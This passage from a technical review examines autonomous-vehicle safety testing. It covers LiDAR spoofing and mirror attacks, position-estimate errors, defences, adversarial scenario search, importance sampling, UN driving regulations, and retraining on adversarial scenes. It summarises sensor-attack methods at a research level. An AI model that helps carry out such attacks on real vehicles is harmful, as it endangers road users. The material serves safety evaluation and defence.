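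The effect also depends on features that simplified test systems leave out. In a 2024 experiment by Lou and colleagues, objects placed around a parked car made the LiDAR detector misplace it. The prediction system then forecast that the parked car would move, which led to hard braking. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo would not have forecast the car's movement, because it can skip forecasts for objects below a certain speed. Apollo also smooths each track before forecasting, and where lane markings are clear it relies mainly on the lane to predict where a vehicle will go.

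A wrong forecast or a delayed detection causes a crash only in some traffic situations. If the LiDAR data arrive late but the road ahead is clear, the car may drive normally. An attacker has to create a vulnerable situation or wait for one, so the search for adversarial scenarios is relevant to these attacks. None of the whole-system tests described here searched over traffic and the sensor attack together.

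### Attacks on the car's estimate of its own position

Many driving systems also use the point cloud to estimate the car's own position (localisation), often by matching the sweep to a stored map. False or missing points can shift the match slightly to one side. The car then follows its planned path accurately but in the wrong place.

A car 1.8 m wide in the centre of a 3.5 m lane has only 0.85 m on either side, so a sideways error of 1 m in its estimated position puts it across the line while its software still places it in the middle. Heading errors matter more for distant actors. If the car's estimated heading is off by 1°, an actor 50 m away appears about 0.9 m to one side of its true position on the map.

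In one test on recorded data, Zhang and colleagues shifted the tested car's estimated position by less than a metre. This also shifted every other vehicle's track, and in the case they illustrate, the prediction model wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the tested car, even though the detector had worked properly. However, they inserted the error directly. A real car would also have satellite positioning and motion sensors to compare with the LiDAR. These limit the damage if the system gives them enough weight.

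### Mirrors and a car that stops for nothing

An attacker can alter a point cloud without a laser. Objects placed on a car's roof can hide the car from a detector, and a mirror can redirect the LiDAR's light. The sensor may then record a false object beyond the mirror, as it can with a polished truck or a wet road. If the pulse never comes back, the object behind the mirror is missing from the point cloud.

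Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested mirror attacks on a Kia Soul with a 128-channel LiDAR and Autoware driving software. Depending on the set-up, the detector labelled the false points created by the mirrors as an unknown object or a car, with a confidence of up to 74%. When Autoware drove at 8 km/h, the car stopped for the false object in every attack they counted as successful. Sometimes the car stopped before starting a turn, and sometimes the object appeared so late that the car braked sharply near the end of the turn.

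Yahia and colleagues don't say how many attempts failed, so the attack's success rate is unknown. They tested in clear, dry weather with one type of spinning LiDAR. Their test is still more modern than the false-wall test because the software included CenterPoint, a neural detector.

Yahia and colleagues' removal result is weaker. A mirror made a traffic cone disappear from the point cloud, and Autoware's map showed the space as free. But the vehicle was stationary in the main removal trials, and they report no removal test with Autoware in control, so the experiment doesn't show that the car would have hit the cone.

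The researchers modelled the false points and inserted them into the LiDAR data of a simulated car in CARLA to study the danger to traffic behind it. The car braked from just over 25 km/h to a stop in about a second, and a following car hit it in all three reported set-ups.

False braking can certainly cause rear-end collisions, but the three-out-of-three collision rate depends on the following car's behaviour as well as the attack, so the rate in real traffic could differ. The simulated follower used a basic rule for keeping its distance and failed to stop. If both cars brake equally hard and the driver behind takes one second to react, a gap of about 7 m is enough to avoid a collision at that speed.

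### Errors that last less than half a second

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, studied how false or missing objects affect a car's controls. They simulated two simple controllers: adaptive cruise control, which kept a distance from the vehicle ahead, and automatic emergency braking, which acted when the estimated time to collision fell below 1.2 s. They ran each of six driving scenarios 120 times without errors, then repeated them with errors inserted.

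The car collided in 27.3% of highway runs when the detector lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 s. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 s late on average. Inserting a false obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and in nearly three quarters of those cases the obstacle lasted less than 0.3 s. Flickering detections made the car alternate between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs.

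These figures suggest that how long a false object lasts matters more than its exact position, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' emphasis on continuity. But they are weak evidence for the size of the effect, because Ganiuly and colleagues inserted the errors after the detector and never altered a point cloud. The study therefore can't show whether a LiDAR attack would produce errors that last that long.

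The baseline results also conflict. Emergency braking should have started only when the time to collision fell below 1.2 s. It started in 6.1% of the runs without errors, but the lowest time to collision in any of those runs was 1.6 s. One of these numbers must be wrong, or the paper has left out part of the controller's rule. The collision rates may depend on the same unexplained settings.

### Matching the defence to the attack

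No single defence covers all of these attacks, because they alter the point cloud in different ways.

| Defence | Attack it answers | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised timing | False points that depend on predicting when the LiDAR fires | Sato and colleagues judge it effective against this attack | Some attacks that remove points don't need the prediction |
| Pulse fingerprinting | Light from another source that adds or removes points | Held an earlier removal attack to about 20% of points on two LiDARs | A newer attack removed at least 96% on the same two LiDARs |
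| Consistency over time | Brief false objects and flickering detections | Cut false emergency braking by 63.7% in Ganiuly and colleagues' simulation | A false object that persists and moves plausibly can pass |
| Agreement between sensors | Objects that only the LiDAR reports or misses | Yahia and colleagues proposed a check but did not build it | Ordinary sensor failures also cause disagreement |

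Manufacturers introduced randomised timing and fingerprinting to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other, and any protection against attackers is a side effect. Stronger fingerprinting needs extra pulses, which either use more laser power, which eye-safety limits restrict, or leave less power for measuring distant objects. Neither method should stop an attack that uses a mirror, because the light that returns is the sensor's own and carries the right fingerprint.

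Checking detections over time can reduce false braking, but it can also make the car brake late. Ganiuly and colleagues required an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking could start, which filtered out many brief false objects. In the earlier example of a pedestrian behind a van, however, the same wait of two extra sweeps made the impact much harder.

Slowing down when detections become unstable avoids some of this conflict. In Ganiuly and colleagues' highway runs with a disappearing vehicle, it reduced collisions from 27.3% to 9.4%. Average travel time rose by 6.8%. Sato and colleagues also recommend slowing down, and they expect software to recognise a removal attack fairly easily, since it leaves an unusual scatter of points.

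Requiring sensors to agree has a similar problem. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss 5% of real pedestrians, independently. A system that requires both to detect a pedestrian would miss 9.75%. One that accepts either would miss only 0.25%, but it would also brake for every false object the LiDAR reports. A rule strict enough to reject false objects therefore makes it easier for an attacker to hide real ones. The system has to judge which sensor is more reliable at that moment, and at night the camera may be wrong.

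Yahia and colleagues tested a thermal camera as a check on the LiDAR. It showed the mirror as a cool patch on a warmer road and detected no heat where the LiDAR reported a false car. They note that the contrast can vanish in hot weather, and they did not connect the camera to Autoware's decisions. Adding more LiDARs may help less than expected, because a car's LiDARs usually cover different areas, so an attacker may need to affect only one.

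Fusion doesn't fully protect against attacks either. Zhang and colleagues cite one attack that altered only the LiDAR data but made that data dominate the combined result, and another that used a physical object to fool both the camera and the LiDAR.

### What these studies did not try on a robotaxi

None of these studies tested a commercial robotaxi. Before publishing, Sato and colleagues informed companies that build highly automated cars, and they acknowledge that vehicles such as Waymo's may have their own countermeasures. Waymo's system is also quite different from the Autoware vehicles in these tests, with several kinds of sensor and a separate check on each path.

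A more informative test would run a car on a closed track at normal road speed, with all its sensors active and its own software driving. It would need repeated runs with and without the attack, because a success rate can be misleading when the detector already misses half the pedestrians, as in the AT128 results. It would also need to record whether the car noticed the interference and slowed down, since a robotaxi that loses one sensor's view of a pedestrian but slows down in time has withstood the attack.

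## What can the failures found say about danger on real roads?

AdvSim made P3 collide in 131 of 409 altered scenes (32.0%). Engineers can use those 131 scenes to start repairing P3, but regulators can learn almost nothing from the percentage about how often P3 would crash in traffic, because AdvSim kept the worst of 75 trials in each scene, however rarely real drivers behave like the simulated ones.

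A search for failures succeeds once it finds a single scenario in which the car fails. Estimating how often the car would fail on real roads also requires knowing how often such scenarios occur there.

### The same 32% can mean very different crash rates

A crash rate adds up all the dangerous kinds of situation, each weighted by its frequency:

crashes per hour = Σ (encounters with situation i per hour) × P(crash | situation i)

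Suppose P3 always crashes in 131 kinds of situation like those AdvSim found, and never in any other. It would then crash about once in 76,000 hours if each kind arises once in 10 million hours of driving, but about once in 76 million hours if each arises once in 10 billion. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) note in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* that matching the average driver in Germany would mean fewer than one accident in 100,000 hours. P3 would miss that target in the first case and crash less than 1/700 as often as the target allows in the second, yet its figure in AdvSim's results would be 32.0% in both.

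A better search also produces failures in a larger share of runs without making the car any more dangerous. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial truck planner in a simulated cut-in. Their program added errors to the other vehicle's position as perceived by the truck. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, while errors chosen by a trained adversary caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs.

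The risk of a crash can be serious even if a test finds no failures. When no failures occur in N independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/N, which is 0.15% here. At that limit, a truck that met ten such cut-ins a day would crash about once every 67 days.

### A small example of importance sampling

The obvious way to estimate a crash probability p is to simulate normal traffic and count the crashes. For a relative error of ε, this takes about 1/(pε²) runs. If p is one in 100,000 and the target error is 10%, that is 10 million runs. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash in any one time step between one in a million and one in a billion. At the same 10% error, that would require between 100 million and 100 billion time steps.

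Importance sampling needs fewer runs. The tester simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so:

estimated p = (1/N) Σ wᵢ × (1 if run i crashes, otherwise 0), where wᵢ = p₀(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here p₀ is the probability of situation xᵢ in normal traffic and q is its probability in the tester's biased sample.

Say that one encounter in 10,000 is a hard cut-in. A tester runs 1,000 simulations and makes half of them hard cut-ins. The car crashes in 160 of the 500 hard cut-ins and in none of the ordinary encounters. Each hard cut-in has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is:

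160 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.000032

The car would therefore crash in about one encounter in 31,000, although it crashed in 32% of the hard cut-ins. Sampling normal traffic directly would take about 31,000 runs to produce one crash.

If one of the 500 ordinary encounters had ended in a crash, its weight would be 0.9999 / 0.5, or about 2. That crash alone would add 0.002 to the estimate, over 60 times as much as the other 160 crashes together, so testing only the encounters that seem most dangerous could miss most of the risk. The tester can't rule out such crashes, because if the car crashed in one ordinary encounter in 1,000, 500 runs would still show no crash 61% of the time.

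Nobody can apply these weights to AdvSim's results afterwards, because AdvSim doesn't give the probability of a movement occurring in normal traffic, and the trajectories it reports aren't a random sample.

### Two estimates for highway traffic

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) started with a model of normal traffic. They trained several neural networks to imitate drivers in videos of a California highway, and used the differences between the networks to represent the differences between drivers. They also chose a probability distribution for each vehicle's starting position, heading and speed.

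The program then learned a biased distribution in rounds. In each round, it simulated a batch of scenarios, picked the most dangerous 1%, and shifted the sampling towards scenarios like those. In the final distribution, the tested car was boxed in and the vehicles behind it drove 20% faster than before. The researchers drew new scenarios from this distribution and reweighted the results as in the example above.

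Each simulation placed six vehicles on a 2 km road. One tested system relied mainly on simulated LiDAR data. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold, so the totals can include near misses. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors.

| Sampling | Simulations | Time to collision below 0.14 s | Time to collision below 0.19 s |
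|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 1,300,000 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 1,330 ± 32 |
| Biased, then reweighted | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| Normal traffic | 100,000 | 20.0 ± 14.1 | 1,320 ± 115 |

For the rarer event, biased sampling reduced the standard error by more than a third compared with the same number of normal runs. But that comparison leaves out the 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations the program used to learn the biased distribution. At 0.19 s, the reweighted estimate is about two and a half standard errors below the estimate from 1.3 million normal runs. This may be chance, or the biased distribution may have seldom produced some kinds of failure, which usually makes the estimate too low.

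In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019), two of the same researchers helped test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system that relies on a camera. They split the rare event into a chain of more common ones:

P(danger) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × P(level 3 | level 2) × …

If each of four levels has a probability of one in ten, the product is one in 10,000, and a tester needs far fewer runs to estimate one in ten than one in 10,000. The program keeps the runs that came closest to a collision, makes small random changes to them, and uses the results to estimate the next level. The method beat direct sampling only for events rarer than about one in 1,000.

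The estimated failure rate was about one in 10,000 simulations. Each simulation lasted up to 10 s at about 20 m/s, so this is roughly one failure per 2,000 km (1,250 miles). A failure meant a time to collision below 0.1 s, so near misses also counted.

OpenPilot had driven more than 10 million miles on real roads. At the simulated rate of one failure per 1,250 miles, it would have had about 8,000 crashes or extreme near misses, yet Norden and colleagues mention a lack of publicly discussed incidents. Human drivers presumably took over in many dangerous situations. Most of the cars also had radar, which the simulation left out. The estimate therefore describes OpenPilot without radar or a supervising driver, in one kind of simulated traffic.

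Norden and colleagues acknowledge that no search can correct for an unrealistic simulator or traffic model. The weights are hardest to check for the rare manoeuvres that lead to crashes. Better sampling, such as the method in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024), gives a more accurate estimate of failure probability for a given traffic model but can't correct errors in the model.

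### Looking for the most likely failure

In adaptive stress testing, a program adds a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's sudden movement, at each time step. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable path to failure has the highest total reward.

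For example, three disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1, together score 3 × ln 0.1 = −6.9. One disturbance with a probability of one in 10,000 scores −9.2. If both routes end in a crash, the program should choose the first. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to a crash, which may not belong to the most common type of failure. Suppose one type of failure has a single path with a probability of one in a million, while another has 1,000 paths with a probability of one in 10 million each. The method would search for the first path, even though the second type would cause 100 times as many crashes.

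*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to LiDAR perception in simulated rain. The tests used 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes, each 20 s long. At each step, the program chose one of three rain rates, and a rain model removed some points, shifted others and added false returns from droplets. The altered point clouds then went through the PointPillars detector, a Kalman-filter tracker, and a network that forecast each vehicle's path.

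A tracking failure meant losing a vehicle or placing it more than 2 m from its true position. A forecast failure meant that the five most confident forecasts all ended more than 15 m from where the vehicle went. Failures that also occurred without rain didn't count. The table gives the share of scenes in which each search found a failure.

| Rain rate | Failures sought | Adaptive stress testing | Random search |
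|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40 mm/h | Tracking or forecasts | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| 5–15 mm/h | Tracking or forecasts | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| 5–15 mm/h | Forecasts only | 29.3% | 21.9% |

Delecki and colleagues' failure rates are the percentages of scenes in which a search found at least one failure in up to 2,000 attempts. A scene in which one random attempt in 2,000 failed counts as much as one in which every attempt failed, so these rates don't mean that tracking fails on half of all drives in heavy rain.

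The details of the failures are more useful than the percentages. For one hand-picked vehicle, losing 15 LiDAR points in a single sweep turned its detected heading by almost 180°, and the system forecast that it would drive the opposite way. An adversarial attack that ignored likelihood removed 112 points from the same vehicle. In another scene, the tested car was waiting at a light when rain made a vehicle driving straight appear to turn into the car's lane. The study included no planner, so it can't show whether the car would have braked or crashed.

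Likelihood scores can also be misleading when the model of the disturbances is wrong. In the truck experiment, Warner and colleagues compared adaptive stress testing with a diffusion model trained to generate varied failures. The diffusion model caused collisions in only nine of 300 runs, but its errors had an average log-probability of −1,491, compared with −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. For runs of equal length, that makes its errors about 10⁵⁹⁹ times as likely.

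That enormous factor comes from multiplying the probabilities of errors at successive time steps as if they were unrelated. If each error has a 16% chance of exceeding one standard deviation in a given direction, the chance of ten in a row doing so is about one in 100 million. But a real detector that misjudges a vehicle's length in one sweep will often do so in the next, so ten such errors in a row might be nearly as likely as one. Warner and colleagues argue that a sensor whose errors stay within their assumed limits should be at least as safe as their results suggest. That holds only if its errors are also no more persistent than the ones they simulated.

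### From perception errors to crash risk

Another approach starts with how often perception fails and estimates how often crashes result. Popov and colleagues modelled a car that moves between eight states, defined by whether it is driving fast or slowly, whether it is at an intersection, and whether there is a hazard that requires braking. They took the rates of moving between states from recordings of human drivers and varied the probabilities of perception failure.

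When perception overlooked one hazard in 1,000, the model gave a 0.1% probability of a serious accident and a 0.12% probability of a minor one within 9,100 hours. In this experiment, the model assumes that the car detects each overlooked hazard after a short delay and can't crash before then, so these figures depend heavily on what happens after the late detection. At one hazard per minute, the car would meet 546,000 hazards and overlook about 546 of them. The combined accident probability of 0.22% implies about four crashes per million overlooked hazards. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that the rate at which hazards turn into accidents may be impossible to measure accurately, so they test a range of values.

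The model also gives perception the same chance of missing each hazard within a state. AdvSim's scenarios show why that can be wrong, since a bus that hides a pedestrian both creates a hazard and makes it harder to detect. Adversarial search can identify conditions that need their own failure probability. Someone would then have to measure how common those conditions are.

Planner failures mattered more than perception failures in the model. With a planner failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was 1.2%. However, how the two compare depends on the values chosen for each, because the model uses a probability per hazard for perception failures and a rate over time for planner failures.

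*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) makes a rougher estimate of how many collisions would remain at a busy intersection if vehicles shared their detections. It starts with 10.95 collisions a year, based on human crash statistics, and assumes that self-driving cars alone would prevent a certain percentage of them. It then uses a correlation between detection quality and collisions to estimate the effect of sharing. Changing only the assumed percentage from 30% to 70% lowers the estimate of collisions remaining after sharing from 3.32 to 1.11 a year.

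Collision rates from tests that insert a fault also need to be adjusted for how often that fault occurs. When Ganiuly and colleagues made a simulated car lose sight of the vehicle ahead, it collided in 27.3% of highway runs. If the fault occurred once in 100,000 such runs, it would lead to a collision in about one run in 370,000.

### When another driver behaves implausibly

Critics of adversarial testing can object that nobody drives like the altered vehicle. Norden and colleagues make this objection, arguing that searches that ignore likelihood tend to return exotic scenarios, while engineers most need to fix less dramatic failures that happen more often.

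An implausible movement can expose a fault that plausible movements would also trigger. If the tested car hits a pedestrian hidden by a reversing bus, it might also hit one hidden by a parked bus.

A tester can check whether a collision depends on unrealistic driving by moving the altered vehicle back towards ordinary driving in small steps until the collision disappears. The tester then counts how often vehicles in real recordings behave at least as badly as the altered vehicle did in the last step that still caused a collision. For example, if a crash with a bus still happens when the bus is parked, it doesn't depend on unrealistic driving, but if it happens only when the bus reverses at one particular speed, it probably does.

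Counting how often such a manoeuvre occurs on real roads takes a lot of data. If a company found no instance in 200 million miles of recordings, it could conclude with 95% confidence that the manoeuvre occurs less than once in about 67 million miles. A fleet that drives hundreds of millions of miles could still encounter it several times.

### When no driver could have avoided the crash

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report that adaptive stress testing often finds crashes the tested car could not have prevented. They added knowledge about driving to the reward, which led the search to a wider range of failures.

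AdvSim's check against the human driver's recorded path shows that a safe path existed, but not that a driver could have found it. For example, the recorded path might be safe only because it happened to pass to the left of a pedestrian nobody could see.

Whether unavoidable crashes should count depends on the purpose of the test. An engineer looking for faults in the planner can ignore them, but an estimate of how many people will be hurt has to include them. O'Kelly and colleagues deliberately count dangerous events without assigning blame. Popov and colleagues leave out accidents that even perfect automation couldn't prevent, and warn that accident statistics may include such cases.

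Warner and colleagues class a collision as unavoidable if the truck would have had to brake harder than its limit of 7 m/s². By this rule, four of the nine collisions that the diffusion method found were unavoidable, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. But the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 s before impact on average, while the time to collision had fallen below 1.5 s about two seconds earlier. Some of the crashes classed as unavoidable may therefore have been avoidable if the truck had braked sooner.

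A better check starts when the danger first becomes visible. Suppose a vehicle cuts in 20 m ahead and the tested car is closing on it at 10 m/s. A driver who takes 0.75 s to react has 12.5 m left and needs to brake at 4 m/s², which is firm but possible. If the gap is only 8 m, half a metre remains after the reaction time, and braking can't prevent the crash. The tester should also check whether steering could have avoided it. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* includes a measure of the sideways acceleration needed to avoid a collision.

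The reference driver must see only what the sensors could have seen. Regulators have now set a standard for that driver's skill. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN regulations adopted in June 2026 require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver.

Some researchers already report preventable crashes separately. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), a study of camera-based detection, counts between two and eight preventable collisions in 465 simulated runs, depending on the detection method.

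### When the failure belongs to the simulator

A failure may also come from errors in the simulated point cloud, which a search for the worst result is likely to exploit. Warner and colleagues say they have not explored the gap between their simulator and reality.

Re-running the scene in a second, independently built simulator is an easy first check. If the crash disappears, at least one simulator models something important incorrectly. A crash that occurs in both may still result from a shared error, such as a missing reflection from wet asphalt.

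The decisive check is to stage the scene with a real car on a closed track. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used simulation to choose track tests for a car running Apollo, then compared recordings from the simulator and the track. In one case on the track, the car failed to detect a pedestrian for at least a second and crashed. The most common failure was in planning, where the car switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and passing them. In another case, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

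These results show that simulation can help testers find real faults. To estimate how many simulated failures would not happen with a real car, testers would need to stage a random sample of them, because staging only the most convincing ones would make the simulator seem more accurate than it is. They would also need to stage some scenes that the car passed in simulation, to find out how often the simulator misses a failure.

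A track test can have its own errors. Artificial rain, for example, may not affect LiDAR the way natural rain does. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) proposes placing a dummy target under sprinklers and comparing its point cloud with recordings of the same dummy, made with the same LiDAR model, in real rain of similar intensity. The same comparison could test the simulated rain in *How Do We Fail?*.

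### What counts as safety evidence

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must show that their virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). They must also run track tests and real-world trials, and monitor their cars after deployment. WAM reports that the rules take effect about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027.

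The central document is a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that the system can drive safely. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, mentions virtual testing in general but not adversarial search. According to a report of a March 2026 meeting, also on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on fixed pass/fail tests. A manufacturer could therefore include adversarial simulation in its argument, but would have to justify how much the results prove. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises draft guidance on simulation credibility and confirmatory tests.

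This flexibility makes sense for adversarial testing. If a regulator accepted any car that failed in fewer than 10% of adversarial scenes, a manufacturer could pass by weakening its search, for example by running fewer trials. A useful submission would state the search method, the number of trials, the limits on each actor and what the manufacturer did about each failure. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the regulations but described them as a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

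*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that its results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. The researchers gave the failures they found to the development team, and also searched for cases in which ACAS X did worse than the existing system. Carmakers could compare a new software version with the old one in the same way. Errors in the traffic model would affect both versions and might partly cancel out, so the comparison would be more reliable than either version's crash rate alone.

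Company-supported and independent studies provide different evidence about danger on real roads. Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, supported the study by Warner and colleagues and employs three of its nine authors. Warner and colleagues attribute the absence of collisions under random errors to the planner's high reliability. Consistent with this, a simple car-following model collided in 40.1% of runs in the same kind of test. But the study covers one manoeuvre, inserts errors after the LiDAR data have been processed, and gives no crash probability for a truck on the road. Norden and colleagues, who had no connection with OpenPilot's maker, estimated a failure rate for OpenPilot, but that system is camera-based. O'Kelly and colleagues used simulated LiDAR data, but tested a research network that no company had deployed.

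*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) combines simulation with tests at Mcity, a closed track at the University of Michigan. The US Department of Transportation partly funded the work. An outside body with both a simulator and a track could re-create the scenarios in which a manufacturer's car failed in simulation and publish how many also made the physical car fail.

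## Does training on adversarial scenarios make the car safer?

Wang and colleagues retrained P3, the system that crashed least in ordinary traffic, on scenarios that AdvSim had generated. Its collision rate in the altered test scenes fell from 32.0% to 17.7%. But extra training on difficult, unaltered real recordings achieved about three quarters of that reduction. Wang and colleagues don't report a new search for adversarial scenarios against the retrained system.

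They first trained P3 for 80,000 steps, then trained two versions for 10,000 more, one on hard real scenes chosen because they left the car little room for error, and the other on scenes altered by AdvSim. At AdvSim's usual speed, searching all 3,953 training scenes would take about 237 GPU hours, or ten days on one GPU. The table gives results on the 409 validation scenes, with collisions counted over five seconds.

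| Training of P3 | Collisions, original scenes | Collisions, altered scenes | Distance from human path, original scenes | Distance from human path, altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.5% | 32.0% | 4.74 m | 6.63 m |
| Continued on hard real scenes | 7.0% | 21.1% | 4.88 m | 5.98 m |
| Continued on AdvSim scenes | 7.3% | 17.7% | 4.76 m | 5.72 m |

Retraining P3 on hard real scenes cut its collision rate in the altered scenes by 10.9 percentage points, and retraining it on AdvSim's scenes cut the rate by 14.3, a difference of about 14 scenes. In the original traffic, both retrained versions crashed slightly less than P3 had before, and their collision counts differed by one scene. By this measure, retraining on AdvSim's scenes did not make P3 worse at ordinary driving. Jerk hardly changed, and lateral acceleration in the original scenes rose by about 6% in both versions.

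The experiment didn't include a third version trained for another 10,000 steps on ordinary recordings, so it can't show how much of the gain came simply from more training. Wang and colleagues also stopped the retraining early but don't say which scenes they used to decide when to stop. If they used the test scenes, the results would look slightly too good.

### The human path as the correct answer

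P3 learns by comparing its plans with a correct path. For the altered scenes, Wang and colleagues kept the path that the human had driven in the original traffic. AdvSim discards any movement that would cause a collision with the car on that path, so no new path is needed.

A path that avoids every collision can still be careless. Suppose the human drove at a steady 10 m/s, and the search makes a bus drift to within 20 cm of the car's path. The car still wouldn't hit anything, so P3 learns to hold its speed, though a careful driver would slow down or move over. P3 can also learn to brake unnecessarily if the human braked for a merging van and the search moves that van elsewhere.

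The way P3 learns limits the damage. It uses a max-margin loss, which in its simplest form is:

loss = max(0, C(human path) − C(other path) + margin)

Here C is the cost that P3 gives a path. The loss is zero when the human path's cost is lower than the other path's by at least the margin, and the margin is larger for paths that hit something. If P3 gives the human path a cost of 5 and a swerve into the bus a cost of 4, a margin of 10 produces a loss of 11. Training then raises the cost of the swerve, which is right whatever the best response would have been. But training also pushes the cost of a path that brakes gently above that of the human path, which is wrong if a careful driver would have braked.

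The test has the same bias as the training because the human path is also guaranteed to be safe in every altered validation scene. P3 could reduce its collisions by reacting less to the altered vehicle and driving more as the human did in the original traffic. Its plans ended 5.72 m from the human path instead of 6.63 m, but better driving could also produce that change. A scene in which a van cuts in and forces the car to brake would distinguish between these explanations, but AdvSim's checks exclude such scenes.

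In one published example, retraining clearly improved P3's driving. The standard version swerved around a reversing bus into a rear-end collision, while the retrained version passed the bus smoothly and returned to its lane.

### Scenes found against other systems

Wang and colleagues also retrained PLT and tested both systems on scenes that AdvSim had found against each of the four systems. Each cell gives the collision rate before and after retraining.

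| System driving | Found against IL | Found against NMP | Found against PLT | Found against P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLT | 9.5% → 7.3% | 14.5% → 12.9% | 31.6% → 14.3% | 22.2% → 15.1% |
| P3 | 6.8% → 5.3% | 14.0% → 11.6% | 13.1% → 10.8% | 32.0% → 17.7% |

Both systems improved in every column, so they learned more than how to handle attacks aimed at themselves. But most of the gains are small. P3's collisions fell by 45% in scenes aimed at it but by only 17% to 22% in scenes aimed at other systems, not much more than the 14% fall in unaltered traffic. The version trained on hard real scenes might have done as well, but there are no figures for it.

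The table also suggests a less favourable explanation for P3's large gain in its own scenes. Retraining may have changed P3 enough that the old attacks no longer matched its weaknesses, without making it much harder to attack. After retraining, P3 still crashed 10.4 percentage points more often in those scenes than in the original traffic. Before any retraining, the same scenes raised the crash rates of PLT and NMP by 10.1 and 9.7 points. The retrained P3 therefore handled the scenes about as well as systems that the search had not targeted when creating them.

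### Old attacks and new searches

Replaying old attacks can exaggerate an improvement. Suppose, for example, that 2% of the permitted movements in every scene make the tested car crash. A search that tries 75 movements at random finds at least one crash in 78% of scenes (1 − 0.98⁷⁵).

Retraining then fixes a random half of the dangerous movements. If the testers replay the movements they found earlier, half of them no longer cause a collision, and the collision rate falls to 39%. A new search would still find a dangerous movement in 53% of scenes (1 − 0.99⁷⁵). If retraining also introduced new faults, the replay would miss them.

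P3's 17.7% collision rate comes from a replay. A new search would probably find more collisions, and without that search, nobody can tell whether the rate would stay below the original 32.0%.

Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, show how easily old attacks stop working. Their method searches for dangerous movements in the CARLA simulator by following gradients. A change in another vehicle's controls affects its distance from the tested car in two ways: it moves the vehicle, and it changes what the tested car senses and therefore how it drives. In simplified form:

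dC/da = (∂C/∂s)(ds/da) + (∂C/∂s₀)(ds₀/do)(do/da)

Here C is the quantity the search minimizes, which falls as the vehicles come closer. The other vehicle's controls and position are a and s, and the tested car's sensor data and position are o and s₀. KING keeps the first term, which needs only a bicycle model of the vehicle's motion. It drops the second, which would need gradients through the sensor and the driving policy. KING still accounts for the tested car's reaction, because it runs a new closed-loop simulation after each change.

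With three minutes of GPU time per route, KING caused collisions in 82.5% of scenes. Using both terms lowered this to 75.8% because each step took longer. Bayesian optimisation, the best method in AdvSim's comparison, reached 65.0%, slightly less than random search. This is probably partly because the search is large, with 640 numbers to choose (two controls for each of four vehicles at 80 time steps).

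Hanselmann and colleagues then retrained a planner called AIM-BEV. They kept only the scenes that a rule-based expert could drive through safely and used the expert's new path as the correct answer, which avoids the problem with AdvSim's recorded path. They held back about 60 scenes for testing, all chosen because AIM-BEV crashed in them before retraining.

| Extra training of AIM-BEV | Collisions, held-back KING scenes | Collisions, hand-made junction scenes | Route completed, hand-made junction scenes |
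|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary driving only | 57.1% | 19.5% | 95.7% |
| KING scenes only | 28.6% | 6.1% | 91.9% |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% | 94.4% |

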